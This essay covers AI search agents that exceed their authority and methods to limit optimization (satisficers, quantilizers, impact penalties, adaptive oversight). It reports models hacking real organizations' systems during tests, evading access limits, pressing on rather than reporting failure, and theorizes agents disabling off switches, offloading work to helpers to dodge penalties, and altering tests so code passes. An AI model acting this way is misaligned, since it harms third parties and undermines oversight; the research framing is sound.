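Several serious incidents began when an agent couldn't complete its task by permitted means. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to access. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

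In one incident, the target computer shut down partway through a test of an internal research model. The model went looking for the target instead of reporting that it was gone. It ended up on the internet, where it mistook other organizations' computers for part of the exercise and broke into them. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company, but that was partly luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from this point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

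In one case, Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its session getting past obstacles to a plan that involved publishing harmful software. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model then accessed a real company's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organizations' systems after it could not abort its task. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the model's fictional target.

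Anthropic doesn't expect such incidents in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. It found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did. An agent can cause serious harm just by persisting with the task it was given.

Claude Mythos 5 usually described the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies took 79% of them as signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly done so at only about 1% of its steps. This fits inertia bias.

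The model's judgment was only part of the problem. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, making it clearer that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. The agents that kept querying a source after judging its results useless also failed to act on what they had recognized.

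### Reminders and a way out

Anthropic also tested what would make the models stop. It inserted a message into the Claude Mythos 5 transcript, near points where the model had taken harmful actions. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model's response depended heavily on how recent the message was.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped (%) |
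|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 55 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 40 |
| No reminder | 0 |

Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to keep going. If so, a limit stated only at the start of a long search may have little effect by the time the agent reaches a sensitive source, and it would be better for the harness to repeat the limit just before a risky step.

Anthropic tried giving the research model new instructions, which said that if a failure in the environment made the task impossible, the model could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. In reruns from the point where the target turned out to be down, the model quit within four turns every time. In reruns from a later point, when its reasoning already included doubts that the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time.

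These results suggest that some agents work around obstacles because they have no accepted way to report failure. If the harness accepts "I couldn't get into the archive" as a valid result, the office assistant has an alternative to breaking in. But the option to report failure worked much better when the model had just met the obstacle than when it had already started to work around it.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

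Milder workarounds also occur outside cyberattack exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, some of them on government websites. Two directly involve searching. Claude got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and it got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents and says that those identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It doesn't report how often such workarounds happen.

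Anthropic has since put more of the control outside the model. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works as a stopping rule based on what the agent is trying to do rather than how many searches it has made.

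### Does searching longer cause side effects?

More searching gives an agent more opportunities to overstep, so even a small risk at each call adds up over a long run. But long searches and side effects can also occur together without the length causing the side effects. A difficult task takes longer and makes a shortcut more attractive. A capable agent may make more calls and also find more ways to go beyond the request. An unauthorized search is itself a tool call, so runs that contain one tend to be longer.

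The evidence is mixed on whether more capable agents overstep more. Among the 13 models that Cao and colleagues tested, those that completed more tasks also overstepped more, with a correlation of 0.86. But when the researchers compared individual runs and adjusted for model family and subject area, completing the task had almost no association with overstepping. Zhang, Li and colleagues found no relationship between completion rates and overstepping across their 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. However, three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so the comparison covered little variation in capability.

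Neither study can isolate the effect of search length. Cao and colleagues adjusted for the number of tool calls in one analysis, but they warn that making more calls may be part of how a capable model comes to overstep, so the adjustment could hide the effect they were looking for. Zhang, Li and colleagues used fairly short tasks and left the effect of length to future research.

Some of their results suggest that a long search alone isn't enough to cause unauthorized actions. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash often explored until it ran out of steps. Depending on the harness, up to 34.3% of its runs failed the task but stayed within the user's authorization, while at most 4.9% failed and overstepped. The test checked only for the unauthorized actions listed for each task, so it may have missed others. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, most data collection happened early, which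 also suggests that agents often overstep before their searches become long.

Anthropic's reminder experiment provides some evidence that continuing makes a difference. With the same model and reminder, the model became less likely to stop as more turns separated the reminder from its next action. But the experiment tested only one model, which was already doing something harmful, so the result might not apply to an agent looking for a contract.

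A better experiment would control how long an agent must search. The office assistant could do the same task many times, with the signed contract turning up at random on the third, tenth or thirtieth permitted search. The assistant would be able to open the mailbox at any point, and the researchers would record when it first did. If its chance of opening the mailbox was the same at every call, longer searches would be riskier only because they contained more calls. If the chance rose as the search went on, searching longer would itself make the assistant more likely to open the mailbox at each call. If the assistant mostly opened the mailbox in the first few calls, shortening the search would do little to protect the colleague.

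A longer search for one contract also means more failures, so the researchers would need a second task that requires as many calls but allows steady progress, such as collecting the renewal dates of thirty contracts. They could repeat both tasks with stronger and weaker models to see how much capability matters when the number of necessary calls is the same. In some runs, they could let the assistant end the task by reporting what it couldn't find. If it opened the mailbox mainly after failed searches, and rarely when it could report the failure, allowing such reports would protect the colleague better than a lower cap on calls.

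## Satisficers, quantilizers and other limits on optimization

A longer search can also lead an agent to a worse plan. An agent can't score a plan on everything its user cares about, so it relies on a simpler measure, which researchers call a proxy. Suppose the office assistant thinks up several plans for finding the renewal date, scores each by how likely it is to confirm the date, and carries out the one with the highest score. The score ignores the colleague's privacy. One plan in 100 involves reading his entire mailbox, and those plans score highest because they are the most thorough.

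If the assistant considers one plan, there is a 1% chance that it will read the mailbox. The chance rises to about 10% with ten plans, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. The assistant's goal is the same each time, but a longer search finds more of the plans whose scores are too high. This is why AI safety researchers describe a longer search as stronger optimization.

The general problem is Goodhart's law, in which choosing by a proxy can break the link between the proxy and the real goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways this can happen and argues that they tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger. Tests with a weak search may therefore miss the worst failures. The results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), however, suggest that stronger optimization remains useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the score.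 The paper models stronger optimization as keeping an ever smaller top-scoring fraction of the options.

### Searching for information and searching over actions

The assistant learns more about the renewal date by reading another permitted document. But when it compares plans and picks the one with the highest score, each extra plan adds a chance that it will choose a plan because of a flaw in the score. Weitzman's Pandora doesn't have this problem because she sees what each reward is really worth.

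An agent's tool calls often both gather information and select among options. If an archive rejects the agent's login, the agent is trying to get in and also learning about the archive with each further attempt. Listing a folder might reveal a file of passwords, which gives the agent a new plan to consider. Reading can also become selection if the agent keeps opening documents until it finds one that states a date confidently enough.

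The proposals below mostly limit the search over actions. They all aim for mild optimization. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. Arbital distinguishes mild optimization from low impact, because an agent could also go to extremes to reduce its impact to zero.

### Satisficers

Giving an agent a limited goal doesn't make it stop. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If it maximizes its expected score, it still has a reason to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999, and so on without end. Similarly, the office assistant could read the signed contract and then search every other source in case the contract has since changed.

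A satisficer avoids this by accepting any plan whose expected score is at least a threshold t. With t = 0.95, the assistant can stop once it is 95% sure of the date. Arbital's objection is that the rule sets a minimum but no maximum, so a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes, however extreme it is. Building a maximizer to do the job passes too, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2011 in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post that the forum LessWrong lists under *Mild Optimization*.

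A search agent could build a maximizer simply by starting a second agent and telling it to make as sure of the date as it can. That plan takes little effort and probably works, so it passes the threshold. The rule also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent takes. One satisficer might think of the shared folder first and another the mailbox, and both would be following the rule.

A threshold gives a search agent a stopping rule if it is set sensibly and doesn't change. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a simulated satisficer with too high a threshold never settled on an option. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 decision-making programs written by computer science students. The programs generally stopped searching once they had a satisfactory value, but they often changed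 the threshold during the search. Simon recommended lowering the threshold after a run of failures. But an agent that can raise its own threshold can search indefinitely, so a harness that relies on the threshold should let the agent lower it but not raise it.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit both which plans an agent picks and how good they must be. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

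Taylor proved a limit on how much harm this can do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions below the top fraction have Q(a) = 0. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under D, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. Therefore, for every action,

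Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm of the trusted distribution.

For example, suppose 10 out of 10,000 trusted trajectories, or 0.1%, open a forbidden file. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 1,000 highest-scoring trajectories. In the worst case, all 10 harmful trajectories are among them, so it opens the file 1% of the time. A maximizer would open it every time if the highest-scoring trajectory was one of the 10.

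The same limit answers the objection to satisficers. If building a maximizer is very rare under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will do it at most ten times as often. No other method gets a better expected score with the same guarantee. A method that picked some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action.

A smaller q gives better scores but weaker protection. Suppose the scores of trusted plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and opening the forbidden file does 5 points of harm. The average score of the top fraction q is 1 − q/2. The table shows what the agent can expect if every harmful plan scores well.

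| q | Average score | Highest chance of opening the file | Average score minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 10% | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 100% | −4.00 |

In this example, a moderate amount of optimization is best. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) notes that if plans with higher scores are hardly better than ordinary ones, just imitating the trusted distribution is safest.

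### Where the bound fails

The bound depends on how often unauthorized actions occur in the trusted distribution. In the Authorization Drift Benchmark, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did something unauthorized in 43% of runs. With that model's ordinary behavior as the trusted distribution and q = 0.1, the bound would be 430%, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%. For the bound to guarantee a rate of at most 1%, unauthorized actions could occur in no more than 0.1% of the trusted trajectories.

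An agent also weakens the bound if it quantilizes each tool call separately. If each call can become up to ten times as likely, a pair of calls that reads a password and then uses it can become up to 100 times as likely, and a specific sequence of ten calls up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilizing whole trajectories keeps the factor at ten, but the agent then has to predict how each trajectory would go before it chooses one.

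The derivation also requires that c(a) is never negative, so it doesn't cover good things that trusted people do but the score ignores. If a careful human assistant usually warns a colleague before searching shared records, and the warning takes time that lowers the score, a quantilizer may skip the warning. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer keeps a guarantee if there is a limit on the size of these hidden benefits. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms are limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

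Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the proxy differed from the real goal. In one, a pinball game, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks and did worse than quantilizers on the real goal. But quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping-robot task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited set of human games, so they only approximated the method in the proofs.

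Taylor's definition gives a search agent a bound but no stopping rule, because it treats the ranking of actions as already complete.

### Drawing plans one at a time

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N options, limits expected harm in the same way. It can pick an action only if that action appears among the N draws, which has probability at most N × D(a), where D(a) is the action's probability in a single draw. Expected harm is therefore at most N times that of a single draw, so best-of-10 has the same factor as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. If 0.1% of options are harmful, best-of-10 picks one at most about 1% of the time, but best-of-1,000 may do so up to about 63% of the time.

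A larger N can make the results of best-of-N sampling worse because the method picks responses that exploit flaws in the reward model that scores them. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this reward hacking occurs when N is large, and presents an alternative that treats uncertain scores pessimistically and doesn't get worse as N grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged responses by how often they win a comparison with another response. They found that best-of-N was still open to reward hacking by this measure, but proved that a variant of it is not. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a softer version that picks among the N responses at random, with a setting for how strongly to favor higher scores.

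A program can also draw plans one at a time from a trusted distribution D and accept the first that scores in the top fraction q. This makes it a satisficer, because it takes the first option above a threshold, and also exactly a quantilizer, because each acceptable plan a comes up first with probability proportional to D(a). It therefore combines a satisficer's stopping rule with a quantilizer's bound on harm. It needs 1/q draws on average, or ten if q = 0.1. But it also needs a trusted distribution and a good estimate of the score that marks the top fraction.

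It must also be able to score plans without carrying them out. If an agent runs ten full trajectories and keeps the best answer, the discarded trajectories still have side effects. If the agent opened the colleague's mailbox in one of them, the mailbox was still opened, even if the manager never sees the resulting answer.

### Aiming for a target

The SatisfIA project studies agents that try to hit a target, or aspiration, instead of maximizing a score. Its basic agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to the target. A satisficer would accept any expected total at or above the target, including the maximum.

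In SatisfIA's example, an agent shopping for apples can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Before setting out, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals for each choice. These are 3 and 6 apples for walking, 2 and 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying at home. The agent can reach any target between 0 and 6 by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between an action that falls short and one that overshoots.

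After each step it rescales the target. If the target is 3 apples and the agent takes public transport, 3 lies halfway between 2 and 4, so at the market it aims halfway between 3 and 6 by buying three or six apples with equal probability. Counting the trips that fail, it comes home with six apples, three or none, each a third of the time. The average is 3, as intended, but the agent brings home exactly three apples only a third of the time.

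An agent can also meet a target on average by producing extreme outcomes. SatisfIA describes an AI asked to restore the climate, which could meet a temperature target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project therefore has the agent choose intermediate actions. Many plans can meet the same target, so the agent can choose among them by a second standard, such as how predictable the result is or how much the plan changes the world.

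A strict target is poorly suited to searching for a fact. If the office assistant had a sure way to find the renewal date and a target probability of 0.9, it would have to fail on purpose a tenth of the time. SatisfIA also allows a range of targets, such as 0.9 to 1, which removes this problem. The assistant could then choose whichever plan in that range opens the fewest private files.

SatisfIA's guarantee assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. Its designers also want the decision procedure written by hand, which rules out agents in which one large neural network makes every decision. A harness could still borrow the idea of choosing the least intrusive plan that is good enough. But the target alone doesn't determine when the agent has looked at enough plans to stop searching.

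### Charging for time

Another approach is to make the agent pay for continuing. Linda Linsefors suggested a version of this in *Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty* (2019), also on LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* list. The agent chooses a finishing time T and maximizes

U(T) − λT

where U(T) measures how good the result is at time T and λ is the charge per unit of time. U has a fixed maximum and minimum, so the agent never works longer than the difference between them divided by λ. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per minute, the limit is 100 minutes. The agent usually has reason to finish sooner, once it expects further work to gain less than the time costs.

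A time penalty gives a stopping rule much like the one in Weitzman's model. But the agent can still optimize as hard as possible in the time it uses, and the penalty may even favor a harmful shortcut. If searching the mailbox takes ten seconds and searching the archive takes an hour, the penalty makes the mailbox more attractive.

Linsefors preferred a penalty on physical time to one on computation, because time passes for delegated work too. But the agent would incur no larger penalty for using a hundred helpers for one minute than for using one. It could also leave a helper running after some time T. Linsefors proposed adding a reward for being off at T, with human judges counting the agent as off only if its helpers were off too. However, Linsefors found no good objective definition of "off".

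### Charging for thought

Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) considers charging an agent for the computation it uses to choose a plan. Kinniment compares this to a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as she likes but cashes in only the best one. If tickets were free, she would keep drawing them until she got a 1. If each ticket costs c and her best is worth z, another ticket improves on it by (1 − z)²/2 on average. Setting that equal to c gives the value at which she should stop:

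z = 1 − √(2c)

This is Weitzman's reservation value for a ticket. If each ticket costs 0.02, she should stop once she gets one worth at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. If each costs 0.5 or more, she shouldn't buy any. She is still maximizing her payoff after costs, but the cost makes her behave like a satisficer. An agent that loses some reward for each plan it considers could settle for a good enough plan in the same way.

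An agent can avoid a penalty on thinking by moving its thinking somewhere the penalty doesn't apply, such as to a second agent. It then has every reason to maximize again. If the agent has a 1% chance of avoiding the penalty at each step, it will do so within 100 steps about 63% of the time. Kinniment hopes the penalty could partly prevent this, because an agent that takes the first good enough plan is less likely to discover the loophole. But even a small loophole weakens the penalty, so the agent searches longer and is more likely to find the next one, and its behavior could change suddenly. Kinniment doesn't expect a simple version of the penalty to work reliably.

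For the office assistant, the harness can close the most obvious loophole by counting every helper's tokens and tool calls toward the assistant's total. But the harness can't easily detect work that the assistant hands to an outside service. A general penalty on computation also penalizes carrying out a careful plan, so it may discourage checking as well as excessive planning.

### What the limits cost

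Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers restrict how an agent plans and carries out all its tasks, and would reduce performance too much for the safety they provide. It adds that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in the most advanced AI systems. Writers at the research organization Forethought also describe training a quantilizer as an open problem.

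Quantilizers lose performance because the bound that limits their harms limits their successes in the same way. If one trusted trajectory in 1,000 solves a task, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most 1% of the time, while a maximizer might solve it every time. This loss is a strong objection for difficult research, where people want an agent to find something they wouldn't have thought of. The objection is much weaker for finding a contract, because a careful human assistant would often succeed and the best possible plan is hardly better than a good one.

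*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to accept some loss. The paper models a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy based on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated tests. It reduces outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can correct any one failure like this, but can't list them all in advance.

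Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's real preferences a safe proxy must contain. The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe alternatives the agent needs in case some are out of reach. They suggest this might be millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous.

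Another theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that is penalized for departing from a harmless but uninformed way of acting. For any limit on how much information a proxy can contain, however low, there is some proxy within that limit and some level of optimization at which the agent does better on average than it would by acting uninformed. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It supports the idea behind quantilizers, that moderate optimization can be better than either none or the maximum. But it doesn't show how to find the right proxy or level, or that the improvement would be large enough to matter.

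Their results apply to a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better by updating the proxy as it works, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. For example, the office assistant can ask before searching a colleague's mail, even if its designer never considered that case.

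## Penalties for side effects, applied to search

An agent needs a measure of intrusion to choose the least intrusive of several good plans. A designer can set a penalty for each harm she has thought of, like the earlier one for opening the colleague's mailbox. An impact penalty is meant to cover the harms she hasn't thought of. It reduces the agent's reward according to how much an action changes the world, or the agent's own abilities, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing.

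Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures the agent's impact, and μ is the weight on impact. They recommend capping u but not R, so that no gain on the task can justify an unlimited impact.

*Low impact agency* (2023) lists three things a designer needs to calculate R: a default world for comparison, a measure of which differences matter, and a model that predicts what an action will do. Armstrong and Levinstein's default is a world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. One of their measures describes the world with a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these variables' values. Only predictable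 differences count, so an AI still has low impact if it makes breakfast for a voter whose whim then unpredictably decides a close election.

### Counting what becomes impossible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what the agent can no longer bring about. Let r(x, y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can never get there. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and S the set of all states, the penalty is

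d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(r(b, y) − r(s, y), 0)

where the sum runs over every state y in S. This is the average loss of reachability. If an action puts a quarter of all states permanently out of reach, and the agent could otherwise have reached them at once, the penalty is 0.25. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

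### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. An office assistant with this baseline might stop a colleague from deleting his own outdated drafts.

If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to rescue a signed contract from a folder that the system is about to erase. The assistant could move the contract, collect its reward and then put it back to avoid the penalty, because the contract would have been erased if the assistant had done nothing. Agents did this with a vase in the same set of tests.

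*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change, and reversing the change later does not reduce the penalty. To catch delayed effects, such as an email scheduled for tomorrow, the designer has to compare how the world would develop after the action with how it would develop if the agent did nothing.

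Some reversals are desirable, however. If the assistant copies a confidential scan into a public folder to read it, it should delete the copy afterwards. The step-by-step baseline penalizes the assistant for making the copy whether or not it deletes it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that no existing baseline prevents the bad reversals while allowing the good ones. It also points out that doing nothing can be disastrous, for example while driving a car. This matters less for search, because an agent can usually stop reading without causing harm.

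### Counting what the agent could do

Reading a file leaves the environment almost unchanged. The agent can still reach nearly every state it could reach before, so relative reachability gives a penalty close to zero even if the file contains a password.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in Turner and colleagues' paper, can register the password because it measures the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. In the averaged form that Krakovna and colleagues use, the penalty is

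d(s, b) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(b)|

where n is the number of auxiliary goals and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could achieve goal i from state s. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times this penalty. Turner and colleagues' original version adds up the changes and divides by the agent's total ability if it does nothing.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding being switched off, which lets it keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. In their tests on small grids, a version that counted only losses disabled its off switch, while the full planning version passed all five tests.

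Suppose the archive rejects the office assistant's login, and the shared folder contains a file with an administrator's password. Opening the file would raise the expected quality of the answer by 0.10. The designer has chosen three auxiliary goals and estimates the assistant's chance of achieving each with the information already in its prompt.

| Auxiliary goal | Chance without the password | Chance with the password | Change |
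|---|---|---|---|
| Change a payroll record | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Send an email | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Create a document | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average change is 0.3. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty is 0.15, which is more than the gain of 0.10, so the assistant leaves the file closed. If the weight were below one-third, or the gain above 0.15, it would open the file.

### Why the penalty may miss the password

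The payroll figure starts at 0 only because the designer based ability on what the assistant already knew. Turner and colleagues define ability as what the agent could achieve by acting as well as possible from then on. By that definition, the assistant could already change a payroll record, because it could open the file at its next step and use the password. Opening the file now would hardly change its ability, so the penalty would be close to 0.

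Their definition also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. Such an agent would know the password without opening the file. A real search agent sees only a small part of its environment. Osogami (2025) notes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that researchers have hardly studied impact measures under those conditions.

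An agent also has to predict what a file contains before opening it. If an unlabeled file has a 10% chance of containing the password, the expected rise in the payroll goal is only 0.09. The average change is 0.03 and the penalty is 0.015, so the assistant opens the file for a gain of 0.10. If it finds the password, the penalty for using it is small under the step-by-step baseline, because the assistant's chance of changing a payroll record is already 0.9 whether or not it acts at the next step. Logging in might raise that chance to 1, which adds a penalty of about 0.017.

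The choice of auxiliary goals matters just as much. If only one of 30 goals involves payroll, the password changes average ability by 0.03 instead of 0.3, and the assistant opens the file. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage a side effect on their grids, but a password may affect far fewer goals than a crate pushed into a corner, which gets in the way of many. Turner and colleagues suggest using goals related to the agent's work, which again requires the designer to anticipate what could go wrong.

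### Privacy and necessary search

Some harms don't change any ability on the designer's list. If the assistant reads in the colleague's mailbox that he is ill, it gets no better at changing a payroll record or sending an email. The designer could add a goal such as answering questions about his health, but then she has to think of every kind of private information. Armstrong and Levinstein's other measures don't solve this either. One treats an AI as low-impact if its presence is hard to detect from the later state of the world, and a secret look through a mailbox may leave hardly any trace.

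The penalty can also discourage searches that the task requires. Suppose the archive has an index, and reading it makes the assistant better at finding two other kinds of record. If the assistant's ability rises by 0.45 for two of three auxiliary goals and stays the same for the third, the average change is 0.3, the same as for the password. If the index and the password file would also help equally with the task, no penalty weight would allow the assistant to read the index but deter it from reading the password.

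Lindner and colleagues describe this problem more generally. When ordinary actions have large measured effects, a high penalty weight makes the agent do nothing, and a low one allows harmful side effects. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with a weight above 1 never reached the goal.

### Adjusting the weight during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that changes as the agent works. It also replaces measures of the agent's ability with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. An overseer can score privacy directly, even when an action doesn't change what the agent can do.

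At each step, the agent proposes several actions, including a safe baseline action a₀. The program picks the action a with the highest value of

U(a) − λₜ Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and λₜ is the current weight. It then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

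Here α is the violation rate the user will accept, and η sets how quickly the weight changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to cancel one violation, a violation rate of one in 20.

Overman and Bayati proved that, after t + 1 actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

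where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the program always choose the baseline action. If λ₀ is 0 and λ̄ is 3, the limit in this example is about 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers' combined scores distinguish every other action from the baseline. If they scored reading the mailbox exactly like doing nothing, no weight could stop the agent from reading it. The program also has to observe each loss, although the guarantee still holds with limited delays and, in a weaker form, with random errors. In search, this may be the hardest condition to meet, because often nobody notices that an agent has read something private. If the program detected only a random half of the violations, a target of 5%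 would allow a true rate of about 10%.

### What the experiments found

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the lowest-effort patch was the baseline. Half the time, the model had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch with only four random files from the project for context.

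| Method | Flawed patches chosen (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Target of 5% | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Target of 10% | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Target of 25% | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| No penalty | 55.0 | 29.0 |

The method kept the rate near or below its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. A program that didn't use them, choosing the most thorough patch 9% of the time and the baseline otherwise, would also have had a rate of about 5% and solved about 13.5% of the problems. The adjusted penalty solved 14.3%, or about two more problems out of 300. The method's main advantage over such a program is that it finds the right level of caution by itself. When the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate stayed within about two points of the target.

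The gain may be small partly because the formula penalizes any difference from the baseline, so even a patch that the overseers consider better loses points.

The results were better in text adventure games, where the violations were unethical choices such as lying or stealing. In one game, a target of 15% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% with no clear loss of reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced the rate from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

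The researchers also compared an adjustable weight with a fixed one in a simulated field where the number of animals changed with the seasons. The two methods harmed animals at almost the same rate (22.9% and 22.5% of steps), but the adjustable one earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. In a winter example, the agent with the fixed weight stood still for up to 33 steps even though there were few animals to avoid.

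A search agent's risks also vary by source, so an adjustable weight could be useful. But a 5% target allows about 50 violations in 1,000 actions, and the weight keeps falling while nothing goes wrong, which makes the next violation more likely. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. It would be equally unsuitable for keeping the assistant out of a mailbox it should never open.

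### Labels on tools

A simpler way to anticipate side effects is to label each tool with what it does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use four labels. A "pure" tool only calculates, a "read" tool looks something up, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as destructive because the sender can't take it back once the recipients have read it.

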